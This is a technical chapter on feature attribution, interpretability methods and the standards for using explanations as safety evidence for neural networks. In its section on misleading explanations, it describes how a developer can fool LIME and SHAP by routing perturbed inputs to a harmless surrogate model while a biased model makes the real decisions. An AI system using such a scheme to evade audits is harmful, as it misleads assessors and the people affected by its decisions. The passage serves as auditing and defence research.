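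A feature attribution method gives each input feature a number for how much it contributed to one output. The features may be a patient's measurements, the words in a sentence or the pixels in an image. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) calls feature attribution by far the most popular approach in explainability research.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) explains a model's output for one input. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results. The coefficients of the simple model are the explanation. LIME needs only the original model's outputs, so it works on any kind of model, but it assumes that a simple model can approximate the original near the chosen input.

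The two-neuron network used earlier to illustrate coverage computes y = |x1 − x2|, and it shows when that assumption holds. Near the input (3, 1), LIME gives x1 a coefficient of +1 and x2 a coefficient of −1, which is correct. Near (2, 2), the output rises when either input exceeds the other, so the best straight-line fit is flat and both coefficients are 0, even though the output depends on both inputs.

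Gradient-based methods use the network's internals and usually run much faster. The simplest takes the gradient ∂S/∂x, which measures how sensitive the predicted class's score S is to a very small change in each feature. For an image, the result is a saliency map, a picture in which the most influential pixels stand out. At (3, 1), the gradients of the two-neuron network are +1 and −1. A variant multiplies each gradient by the input value, which gives 3 and −1.

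Gradients can miss important features when a score has levelled off. If a detector is already certain that it sees a pedestrian, a tiny change to any one pixel may have no effect. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline b, such as an all-black image, to the actual input x:

IG_j = (x_j − b_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + α(x − b))/∂x_j dα

With the baseline (0, 0), the input (3, 1) again gets attributions of 3 and −1. They add up to 2, the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline. With the baseline (0, 4), x2 is the larger input for the first two-thirds of the path, so the gradients there have the opposite signs, and both attributions are −1. The engineer's choice of baseline alone changes the attribution for x1 from 3 to −1.

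McDermid and colleagues give a medical example of what attribution can add to ordinary testing. They trained two neural networks on 1,839 intensive-care admissions to predict whether a patient would be ready to come off a ventilator within the hour. The networks were almost equally accurate on 231 other admissions, at 86.5% and 87.1%. The team applied DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input. In one network, ethnicity, gender and age had almost no importance, and the features with high importance largely matched what a clinician would consider. In the other, age and gender had more importance. The team warns that this doesn't prove the first network is less biased, but it gives a regulator good questions to ask.

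### Shapley values

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. The features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are known, and let n be the number of features. The Shapley value of feature j is

φ_j = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

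The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out j. The first bracket is a weight that makes every order of adding the features count equally, and the second is what j adds when it joins the features already in S.

Two features can be added in only two orders. Suppose a ventilator model uses only alertness (A) and depth of breathing (B). Its estimated probability that the patient is ready is 0.1 with neither feature, 0.4 with A alone, 0.2 with B alone and 0.8 with both. A adds 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 if it comes first and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 if it comes second, an average of 0.45. B adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, an average of 0.25. The two averages sum to 0.7, which is the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.8.

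The phrase "when it knows A" is difficult to apply because a trained network needs a number for every input, so the software has to fill in the missing one. It could use the average depth of breathing, a value from a randomly chosen patient, or a value from patients who are equally alert. These choices can produce very different explanations.

| | First way of filling in | Second way of filling in |
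|---|---|---|
| v(none) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| v(A) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| v(B) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| v(A, B) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Shapley value of A | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Shapley value of B | 0.25 | 0.60 |

Alertness is the more important feature in one column and depth of breathing in the other, even though the model, patient and prediction are the same and the arithmetic is correct in both. A safety engineer who receives only the final scores cannot tell which choice produced them.

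Exact calculation also takes a lot of computation, because each extra feature doubles the number of sets. The ventilator networks had 25 features, which makes about 34 million sets for a single patient. KernelSHAP therefore approximates the result by fitting a weighted linear model, much as LIME does, and works with any model. TreeSHAP is a faster method for models built from decision trees.

### Concepts and counterfactuals

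Safety arguments often need explanations at a higher level than pixels. An engineer may want to know whether a pedestrian detector responds to wheelchairs, which a map of bright pixels doesn't show directly. Concept-based methods start from examples chosen by a person, such as fifty images with wheelchairs and fifty without. They record the activity of one layer of the network on each image and find the direction in that layer that best separates the two groups. They then check whether moving along this direction raises or lowers the score for "pedestrian". This gives the engineer a usable finding about wheelchairs, but only if someone thought to test for them. If every wheelchair in the examples is indoors, the direction may represent rooms rather than wheelchairs.

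A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. The software takes the model, one input and the desired output, and searches for the smallest change to the input that produces that output. For a hospital patient, the explanation might be the change in condition that would allow discharge.

Which change is smallest depends on how the engineer measures distance. In the two-neuron network, the input (7, 1) gives y = 6, which exceeds the limit of 5. Lowering x1 by 1, raising x2 by 1 or moving each by a half would bring the output back to 5. All three are equally small if distance is the total of the changes, but moving each input by a half is smallest if distance is measured in a straight line. McDermid and colleagues describe the choice of measure as a subject of continuing research.

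Adversarial examples come from a similar search, but developers mostly use them to find weaknesses during training. Another example-based method identifies the training examples that most influenced a model. The direct way is to delete an example, retrain the model and see what changes. This is impractical for a large dataset, so researchers usually estimate the effect mathematically.

### When methods disagree

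*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) measured how often popular attribution methods give conflicting results. The researchers interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they often met such conflicts, and used the interviews to define six measures of agreement. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that are in the same position. If one explanation lists speed, distance and light, and another lists distance, speed and rain, their feature agreement is 2/3 and their rank agreement is 0. Other measures compare the signs of the contributions or the order of selected features.

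The team applied six methods to eight models trained on four datasets of tables, text and images. One dataset, COMPAS, covers 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced opposing rankings for multiple defendants. Feature agreement was somewhat higher, but the team compared the top five of only seven features, so any two lists had to share at least three and the score could not fall below 60%.

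Disagreement was worse for text, which has many more features. On a model that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top eleven words. For images, LIME and KernelSHAP worked with patches and had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the image, worked with single pixels and had a correlation of only 0.001.

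Some disagreement between explanation methods is harmless. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in an input, while a Shapley value measures an input's contribution relative to a baseline, so both can be correct and still differ. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Explain to Question not to Justify*, argue that there is no single best method and that engineers should examine a model with several. This is good advice for exploring a model, but it is less helpful when an engineer must decide whether a braking system depends on a faulty sensor and the methods point to different sensors. In a follow-up survey by Krishna and colleagues, 86% of responses showed people choosing between methods by arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite, or not knowing how to choose.

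*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more, with the developer controlling how much. This could spare an engineer some confusing results, but two methods that share a flaw can still agree on the wrong answer.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no method can rank correlated features in a way that is faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose a vehicle has two speed sensors that nearly always give the same reading. One training run may produce a network that relies on the left sensor, and another may produce an equally accurate network that relies on the right one. A faithful ranking must put a different sensor first for each network, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. A complete ranking must always put one sensor above the other, so a tie cannot resolve the conflict.

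The proof takes four lines, and a computer has checked it. Engineers can avoid the contradiction by allowing ties or by averaging over many trained networks, but an average doesn't describe the one network they install. This situation is likely to be common in safety-critical systems, which often duplicate sensors deliberately.

### Saliency maps that ignore the network

An explanation of a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In the first, they replaced the network's weights with random ones, starting from the output layer and working backwards, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels.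 That network has learned nothing about how images relate to their true labels, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained one.

Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. GradCAM produces a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, which still retains information about position in the image. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed however much of the network the team randomised. The team also found that an edge detector, which involves no training, produces maps very similar to those of some saliency methods.

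With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible in the map after the team had randomised several blocks of the network, although the signs of the attributions were scrambled almost at once. The method multiplies the gradients by the input, so the bird's shape survives even when the gradients are meaningless. An assessor who judged these maps by eye could easily accept an explanation of a network that had learned nothing.

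The 2021 paper *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* raises a fair objection to the tests by showing that their results depend on the task. In a typical photograph, the object is the only thing worth highlighting, so a trained and a random network may produce similar maps. When the study combined several objects in one image, with only one of them determining the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed.

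The objection weakens the case for banning particular methods. It also means a safety team can't rely on a published pass or failure and has to repeat the test with its own network and its own kind of images. Even a pass shows only that the map depends on the network, not that the map is correct.

### Misleading explanations

Developers can also make explanations misleading on purpose. Krishna and colleagues cite a demonstration of this on LIME and SHAP by Slack and colleagues. Both methods create altered copies of real cases. Many of these copies are unrealistic, such as a newborn baby with ten years of employment, so a developer can train a detector to recognise them. The system then sends real cases to a biased model and altered copies to a harmless one. As a result, LIME and SHAP accurately describe the harmless model, which makes none of the real decisions.

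An assessor who can only submit inputs and read outputs may not notice the detector and the second model. One who can inspect the whole system should find them fairly quickly, which is a good argument for white-box access. But access is not a complete defence. Adebayo and colleagues cite two further teams that manipulated saliency maps, even though these maps use the network's internals.

Explanations can also mislead when nobody has manipulated them. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that they can mislead badly when the method is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, the attribution for a feature depends only on that feature's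 own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, and people often cite this as a reason to trust them.

Even with a single feature, an attribution from a complete method does not show whether a small increase in the feature will raise or lower the output. For example, two models could have a baseline of 0 and an input of 4. The first is f(x) = x/2. The second is g(x) = 2x up to x = 2 and g(x) = 6 − x after that. Both output 0 at the baseline and 2 at the input, so any complete method must give the feature an attribution of 2 in both. But raising x slightly above 4 increases f and decreases g.

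Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to realistic networks by treating the user's task as a statistical test. The user must decide between two possibilities, such as whether the output rises or falls with a feature. Sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities of deciding correctly in each case. For someone who guesses without using the evidence, they add up to 1. If the attribution method is complete and linear, no rule for reading its attributions can guarantee a higher total across all the models that the network's design allows.

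The result assumes that the network can represent many piecewise linear functions, which ReLU networks of reasonable size can. It does not hold for linear models, where most attribution methods give the right answer. It also describes the worst case, so it does not show how often real networks mislead people. The paper's experiments on eight standard datasets suggest that the problem occurs in practice too.

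An attribution of zero is just as unreliable, because the output may still be sensitive to the feature. DeepLIFT usually gives similar results to integrated gradients, so the near-zero importance of ethnicity in the ventilator network does not show that the network ignores ethnicity.

Huang and Marques-Silva have criticised Shapley values on related grounds, by comparing them with the features that logically guarantee an output. A model with two inputs, each 0 or 1, illustrates the problem. It outputs 1 whenever the first input is 1. If the first input is 0, it outputs 4 when the second is 0, and 0 when the second is 1. For the input (1, 1), the first input alone guarantees the output of 1, and the second makes no difference. Averaging over both possible values of each missing input gives v(none) = 1.5, v(first) = 1, v(second) = 0.5 and v(both) = 1. The Shapley value of the first input is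 therefore 0, and that of the second is −0.5.

Shapley values describe how an output came to differ from the average, and here the second input does lower the average. They were never a test of what guarantees an output, so it is fair to defend them on this point. But an engineer who removes a redundant sensor because its score is 0 will still have made a mistake.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to answer that question. For example, an engineer can check whether the output rises near x = 4 by evaluating the model at 3.9 and 4.1. Safety engineers already know how to plan and document this kind of ordinary testing around a chosen point.

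### Measuring faithfulness

*XAIR* (2023), a review of 227 articles on explainable AI, uses "fidelity" to mean faithfulness. Measuring it directly would require knowing the true explanation, and engineers who knew it would not need the method. Researchers have tried several substitutes for direct measurement.

One way to test an explanation method is to compare its output with an expert's opinion, for instance by checking whether a map highlights the tumour that a radiologist has outlined. Biecek and Samek point out that a mismatch may come from the model rather than the explanation method. If a model identifies tumours from a hospital's watermark, an accurate map should highlight the watermark, but a test based on the radiologist's outline would count that map as wrong.

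Deletion tests remove the features with the highest scores and measure how far the output falls. Like Shapley values, they depend on what replaces a removed feature. In the two-feature ventilator model, each explanation passes when the test fills in removed features the same way the explanation did. The first way of filling in makes the output fall by 0.6 without A and by 0.4 without B, so the test ranks A as more important. The second makes it fall by 0.2 without A and by 0.7 without B, so the test ranks B as more important.

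Remove and Retrain (ROAR) avoids giving the model unusual inputs by training a new model without the removed features. But this measures what the new model can learn. If one of the duplicate speed sensors is removed, the new network would use the other and perform as well as before. ROAR would then rate the removed sensor as unimportant, although the installed network may depend on it completely. ROAR also requires the training data and enough computing time to retrain the model repeatedly.

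Metrics for evaluating explanation methods conflict because they measure different things. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that guided backpropagation and a related method do better than others on several metrics but still fail the randomisation tests. A developer who chooses the metric can make a weak method look good, so an assessor needs to know why, and ideally when, the developer chose that metric.

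### Grouping a network's errors

Explanations have been more useful for sorting failures than for justifying decisions. In *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) describe HUDD, a method they developed with IEE, which supplies sensing systems to car makers. One of these systems uses a camera to work out where a driver is looking.

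HUDD starts with the test images that the network got wrong. For each image, it uses layer-wise relevance propagation to calculate how relevant every neuron was to the output. This technique passes the output score backwards through the network, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed it in proportion to their contributions. For example, a neuron with a relevance of 6 that received contributions of 2 and 1 passes back 4 and 2. The resulting table of relevance values for a layer is its heatmap.

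The software then measures the distance between the heatmaps of every pair of images and groups similar images into clusters. It repeats this for each layer and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters. An engineer looks at a few images from each cluster and tries to identify what they have in common.

In the gaze system, some clusters contained eyes whose pupils were barely visible. Others contained gaze angles close to the boundary between two of the eight directions the network could report. One cluster showed eyes looking straight ahead, a direction the developers had not included. Retraining on the eight directions could not have fixed this, because the mistake was in the specification.

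Fahmy and colleagues tried HUDD on six networks, four of them for monitoring drivers. In the table, engineers are assumed to inspect five images per cluster. The last two columns compare retraining on images selected by HUDD with retraining on images selected by the better of two conventional methods.

| Network's task | Wrong test images | Clusters | Share to inspect | Original accuracy | Retrained, conventional | Retrained, HUDD |
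|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 1.5% | 95.95% | 95.80% | 96.23% |
| Closed eyes | 506 | 14 | 13.8% | 88.03% | 92.33% | 94.41% |
| Head position | 1,580 | 17 | 5.4% | 44.07% | 66.73% | 68.13% |
| Facial landmarks | 1,554 | 71 | 22.8% | 44.99% | 73.83% | 75.23% |
| Eyeglasses | 838 | 14 | 8.4% | 84.12% | 96.67% | 97.04% |
| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 4.3% | 81.65% | 92.73% | 93.03% |

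Retraining with HUDD raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, but most of that gain came from the retraining itself, as HUDD outperformed the better conventional approach by only 0.3 to 2.1 points. Its main value for safety is in the clusters it produces.

To check the clusters, the team used images from simulators, which record settings such as the angle of the head. They counted a cluster as having a plausible cause if its images had unusually similar values for a setting known to cause problems, and the average of those values was close to a problematic one. This was true of 87% of the clusters for gaze, 57% for closed eyes and 88% for head position. When the team looked at the remaining clusters, they often found a cause that the simulator did not record. In two of them, the people were showing their teeth, which stood out in the grey images and did not appear in the training set.

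HUDD only requires heatmaps to be similar for images that fail for the same reason, and an engineer can check that by looking at the images. It avoids several of the problems with attribution because the heatmaps do not have to be a true account of the network's reasoning.

Fahmy and colleagues say that inspecting the clusters requires no particular skill, and the same group's later user study found that people could identify the cause from five random images per cluster. Deciding what the cause means for safety is harder. A bag in a child seat may cause only a false alarm, while a misread gaze may keep the system from detecting that the driver isn't watching the road. Someone who knows the vehicle has to judge how likely each situation is, how much harm it could do, and whether to retrain the network or add another sensor. The 2020 study did not measure how much time HUDD saves.

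A later comparison casts doubt on the need for heatmaps. In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023) tested 99 combinations of techniques on six networks. They added known faults to images, such as blur, darkness or a hand over the mouth, and measured purity, the share of a cluster's images that have its most common fault. Combinations using HUDD, other heatmaps or a compressed version of the image had a median purity of 65%. Combinations that described each image with a standard, publicly available image network, without using the failing network's internals, had a median purity of 80%.

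Heatmaps did worse partly because they show which parts of an image influenced the network's output. Blur affects every pixel, so two blurred faces can have quite different heatmaps. The recommended combination, which used no heatmaps, reached an average purity of 94.3% and identified 96.7% of the added faults.

The added faults may have favoured methods based on appearance, since blur and darkness are easy to see. On failures that the networks already had, a version of HUDD produced the purest clusters, at 92% against 87% for the recommended combination. But it found only 91% of the failure types, while the recommended combination found all of them. Attaoui and colleagues put finding every failure type ahead of purity, which is the right priority for safety.

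Both approaches are worse at finding rare failures. For faults that made up less than 18% of the failing images, the recommended combination identified 85%, compared with 100% of the more common ones. No combination did well on faults that made up less than 5% of the failing images. Clustering cannot find a failure that is missing from the test images, so what it finds depends on which images people choose.

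### Explanations for users and explanations for engineers

Biecek and Samek think that much of the confusion about explainable AI comes from mixing two purposes. What they call BLUE XAI serves the people affected by a decision, such as a patient or a bank customer. Its explanations have to be simple, and they help people decide whether to accept or challenge a result. RED XAI serves the people who build, audit and debug models. Its explanations may be complicated, but they have to be faithful to the model and help someone find or fix a fault. The colours come from computer security, where a blue team defends a system and a red team attacks it to expose its weaknesses.

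The division affects how to evaluate a method. Asking patients whether they understand an explanation makes sense if patients will read it. An engineer would learn very little from their answers about a tool for finding errors, which should be judged by the errors it finds. Biecek and Samek found that most of the widely cited 2023 reviews they looked at focused on users and trust. They see RED XAI as the neglected side, with more to offer safety.

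HUDD clearly belongs on that side. Assessors are harder to place, because they neither build the model nor live with its decisions. McDermid and colleagues distinguish eight groups with an interest in explanations, including regulators, accident investigators and insurers. A regulator deciding whether to approve a system needs an account of its overall behaviour, while an investigator may need an explanation of one decision made months earlier. McDermid and colleagues also stress that an explanation can describe how a model reached a result without showing that the result was justified. To justify the result, the developers have to defend their choices, such as which data they used and how many false alarms they accepted to miss fewer pedestrians.

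### Mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability aims to work out the procedure a network has learned. Researchers record the network's internal activity on many inputs and look for neurons, or combinations of neurons, that respond to something recognisable. They form a hypothesis about how these parts work together and test it by switching parts off or replacing their values. The result is a description of a mechanism, called a circuit.

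An engineer can describe the two-neuron network completely. The first neuron measures how far x1 exceeds x2, the second measures how far x2 exceeds x1, and the output is the size of the gap between the inputs. Setting the first neuron to 0 confirms this, because the output for (3, 1) falls from 2 to 0 while the output for (1, 3) stays at 2. An engineer who knows this mechanism can see that the output will exceed the limit of 5 whenever the inputs differ by more than 5, a violation that the twelve coverage tests described earlier missed.

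Large networks are much harder to read, partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers commonly train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a layer's activity as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features are often easier to name than neurons. But the rewritten version is an approximation, so researchers have to check how faithful it is, as with any other post hoc explanation.

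Explanation methods produced impressive but patchy results in 2025. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced mechanisms in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, reported that sparse autoencoders were worse than simple linear classifiers at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts.

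Both teams studied language models, which differ greatly from the networks that detect pedestrians or control engines. No published case appears to have used a circuit as safety evidence for a road vehicle, an aircraft, a railway or a medical device. Kurd and Kelly's gas-turbine network is probably the closest example, but they built it from readable rules. An engineer who starts from an ordinary trained detector would have to show that the circuits cover every situation in the hazard analysis, including those with unusual pedestrians, for whom the network may use a different mechanism or none.

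## Standards, tool qualification and what assessors accept

An explanation can help an engineer repair a detector, but it counts as safety evidence only if an assessor accepts it, and assessors work from standards. A contributor to the seminar report *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019) proposed the motto "Explainability first!" for machine learning, "at least in the eyes of external safety assessors". Standards bodies have since published several documents on explainability, but an explanation still doesn't have the standing of a coverage report.

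A coverage report has that standing because people have settled four things about it. For MC/DC, the strictest of the code coverage measures described earlier, they are these:

- everyone uses the same definition;
- everyone measures it the same way;
- there is a pass mark, since IEC 61508 lists 100% coverage and recommends it most strongly at SIL 4;
- suppliers sell measuring tools that come with evidence of their own reliability.

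For explanations of neural networks, the definitions are nearly settled and the other three are not.

### Requirements, guidance and law

An ISO or IEC International Standard can set requirements, which a developer must meet to claim conformity. A Technical Specification (TS) or Publicly Available Specification (PAS) can also set requirements, but committees use these forms when a subject is still developing or a document is needed quickly. A Technical Report (TR) contains information but no requirements. None of these documents is compulsory unless a contract or a regulator makes it so.

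The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is identical to ISO/IEC TR 5469 and covers AI in safety functions in any industry. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025), or TS 6254, covers explanation methods for any kind of AI. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or PAS 8800, extends existing car standards to AI. One of those standards, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as glare obscuring the view of a camera system that is working as designed.

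A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is developing TR 5469 into a series of specifications, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains the examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. According to BSI, the British standards body, the scope of Part 3 includes AI that engineers use to design, develop and verify safety functions.

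The European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act leaves road vehicles, aircraft and railways largely to their own sector laws. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set objectives for explainability in a 2024 concept paper, which serves as guidance. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on a first regulatory proposal for AI.

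| Document | Status | Provision on explanations |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Report, 2024; guidance | Points to consider when judging explainability |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Specification, September 2025; guidance in content | Definitions and a catalogue of methods |
| ISO 21448 | Standard, 2022; requirements and recommendations | Recommends analysing interpretability |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Specification, December 2024; requirements | A safety argument specific to each project |
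| ISO/IEC TS 22440-3 | Draft, 2026 | Examples of application |
| EU AI Act | Law; high-risk duties from 2027 and 2028 | Output that users can interpret |
| EASA concept paper | Guidance, 2024 | Objectives for explainability |

### From definitions to measurements

ISO/IEC 22989, the general AI vocabulary standard, defines explainability as the property of an AI system to express the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand. TS 6254 defines it as a property that lets a given audience comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour. The definitions are similar, but a system could meet one and not the other. In the ventilator model used earlier, the Shapley values of 0.45 for alertness and 0.25 for depth of breathing express the important factors, but a doctor who reads them may still not comprehend why the model rates this patient as ready.

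TS 6254 uses "explainability" as an umbrella term because, according to its introduction, the field suffers from "a certain terminological inconsistency". It sorts methods into four groups: empirical analysis, post hoc interpretation, inherently interpretable components, and systems whose architecture or task produces explanations. It also classifies what an audience needs, for example by the audience's expertise and by how complete and deep the explanation must be. An annex covers concerns and limitations. This vocabulary at least lets a developer and an assessor agree on which kind of explanation they are discussing.

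TS 6254 does not provide a basis for agreeing on whether an explanation is good enough. Its scope is to describe methods and give guidance on where they apply. One clause covers evaluating the part of a system that produces explanations, but it describes possible evaluations without requiring two developers to choose the same one.

TR 5469 lists four considerations for a good explanation: whether enough information about the system is available, whether the intended recipient can understand it, whether it is consistently correct, complete and reproducible, and whether it is adequate for the confidence required. An engineer could test reproducibility by running LIME ten times with different random perturbations of the same input and comparing the feature rankings. There is no comparable test for correctness, because engineers cannot directly measure how faithful an explanation is to the model.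 TR 5469 warns that information about a decision can be clear and coherent and still be inaccurate or incomplete.

It also gives a good reason for caution about partial explanations. Heat maps of a network's internal nodes help engineers understand its behaviour, especially when it departs from what they intended. But an explanation drawn from the middle layers is not enough to show that the network behaves safely, because unexplained processes in other layers can invalidate the explanation. For example, a pedestrian detector's middle layer might respond correctly to every wheelchair while a later layer suppresses that response at night.

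TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and nobody knows a sufficient set of methods for Class III. Deep learning models are more likely to be in Class II or III, while the C++ libraries that run them can be in Class I. If people could fully explain a trained model's behaviour, they could treat the model as Class I too, which would give explanation a much larger role.

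The report considers this the harder of two approaches. The other is to examine how the developers built the system, including how they chose the data and whether the data covers every risk found in the hazard analysis. TR 5469 describes explainable AI as a future solution and considers it impractical for now to demand sufficient explanation of every Class II system. Even so, it recommends evaluating and documenting how interpretable a model is, which helps developers choose between models and investigate failures.

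The report also finds many existing white-box testing techniques inefficient or ineffective for AI, because the structure of most models trained on data does not correspond to that of the problem. Its annex reviews the techniques in IEC 61508 one by one. It finds that code coverage can be applied to the code that describes a model, though it is less informative than usual. Formal verification is possible to some extent, but hardly for a whole AI system.

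A separate clause on technological maturity covers the unknown or hard-to-assess risks that new technologies bring. It concerns the technology used to develop an AI system in general, but the reasoning applies equally to an explanation method. If engineers rely on a new method to approve a network, they take on the method's unknown weaknesses as well as the network's.

### Pass marks

ISO 21448 comes closest to setting a pass mark. According to *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels et al., 2024), the standard recommends analysing the interpretability of machine-learning software to show that its decisions rest on relevant data, not artefacts. A team can then include this analysis in the pass/fail criteria for validating the model.

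The team still has to invent the criterion, for example that at least 80% of the highlighted area must fall on the pedestrian in at least 95% of test images. Nothing in the literature on explanation methods supports those numbers. The result would also depend on the explanation method, and a method that fails the randomisation tests, such as guided backpropagation, could still meet the criterion.

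PAS 8800 sets no general threshold. Its introduction says that uses of AI vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. It concentrates instead on principles for building a safety argument for each project. The developer proposes what the evidence must show and defends that choice, and the assessor judges the whole argument. The AI Act also requires sufficient transparency without giving a figure.

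Not setting a fixed threshold is probably the right decision for now, because a threshold on a poor measure would be worse than none, as neuron coverage showed. But without a threshold, developers cannot know in advance whether an explanation will satisfy the assessor, and one assessor may accept what another rejects.

### How standards treat tools

Tool qualification shows that engineers can trust a software tool enough to use its output as safety evidence. The first step is to work out what would happen if the tool made a mistake. A faulty compiler can put an error into the program, whereas a faulty coverage tool can only hide untested branches, for example by reporting 100% coverage when the true figure is 90%.

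IEC 61508 divides development tools into three classes:

- T1 tools contribute nothing to the executable program, for example a requirements editor that generates no code.
- T2 tools support testing or verification, so their errors can hide a defect but cannot create one.
- T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that contributes to the program.

For T2 and T3 tools, the developer needs documentation that defines the tool's behaviour and limits, and must assess how far the project relies on the tool. T3 tools also need evidence from earlier use or validation that they behave as documented.

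Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, a tool's confidence level (TCL) depends on two ratings, tool impact and tool error detection. Tool impact is TI2 if an error in the tool could introduce a fault into a safety-related product or leave one undetected, and TI1 otherwise. Tool error detection is TD1 if the team has high confidence that it would prevent or notice the tool's error, TD2 if its confidence is medium, and TD3 in all other cases.

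| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. The other two levels require it, and TCL3 is the more demanding.

Aviation uses DO-330, which has five tool qualification levels (TQLs), with TQL-1 the strictest. The level depends on how critical the aircraft software is, whether the tool could insert an error or only miss one, and whether the developer uses the tool's output to justify skipping other checks.

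Under these rules, whether a tool needs qualification depends on how it is used. An engineer who looks at SHAP values out of curiosity, and relies on other evidence for safety, does not need to qualify the tool that computes them.

### Taking a SHAP library through ISO 26262

Suppose an emergency-braking network receives 20 signals, including the wiper setting, and its output runs from 0 to 1. Under a safety requirement, the wiper setting must not affect the decision to brake. The team uses a SHAP library to calculate the setting's Shapley value in 5,000 recorded situations and accepts the network if the average absolute value is below 0.01.

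An error in the library that computes Shapley values could produce a value near zero for the wipers when the network does depend on them, so the tool impact is TI2. Nobody can tell from a chart of the values that one of them is wrong. If the chart is the only check, error detection is TD3 and the library needs qualification at TCL3, for which ISO 26262 offers four methods.

| Route | What the team needs | What is missing |
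|---|---|---|
| Confidence from use | Systematic records of errors from earlier, comparable use | Users rarely know the true explanation, so they cannot recognise and report most wrong ones |
| Evaluation of the development process | Evidence that the tool's developers followed a suitable process | Records of the kind that safety-tool suppliers keep |
| Validation | Tests showing that the tool fulfils its specified purpose | Realistic networks with known correct explanations |
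| Development to a safety standard | A library written under such a standard from the start | The common SHAP libraries began as general-purpose research software |

For the two most demanding of the four automotive integrity levels, the standard favours validating the tool or developing it to a safety standard over the other routes.

The gap in development records could be closed with money and effort. Certification bodies already approve conventional analysis tools after examining the supplier's processes, error analysis, safety manual and handling of bug reports. A company could produce the same evidence for a SHAP library. TR 5469 notes that certified tools are difficult to require in AI development because it typically involves off-the-shelf software. It contrasts TensorFlow, which developers use to build and train models, with TensorRT, a certified product that converts trained models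 for use in the final system.

Validation is the main obstacle, although part of it is easy. The team can check that the library returns 0.45 and 0.25 for the two-feature ventilator model, and repeat the test with other models small enough for exact calculation. Passing these tests shows that the library calculates Shapley values correctly for the chosen way of filling in missing features. The team still needs evidence that the wiper setting does not affect braking, which these tests do not provide.

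The team can reach the wrong conclusion even if the library calculates everything correctly. Suppose the wiper setting has a Shapley value of 0.9 in ten of the 5,000 situations and 0 in the others. The average is 10 × 0.9 / 5,000 = 0.0018, well below the limit of 0.01, so the team approves a network that depends heavily on the wiper setting in those ten recorded situations.

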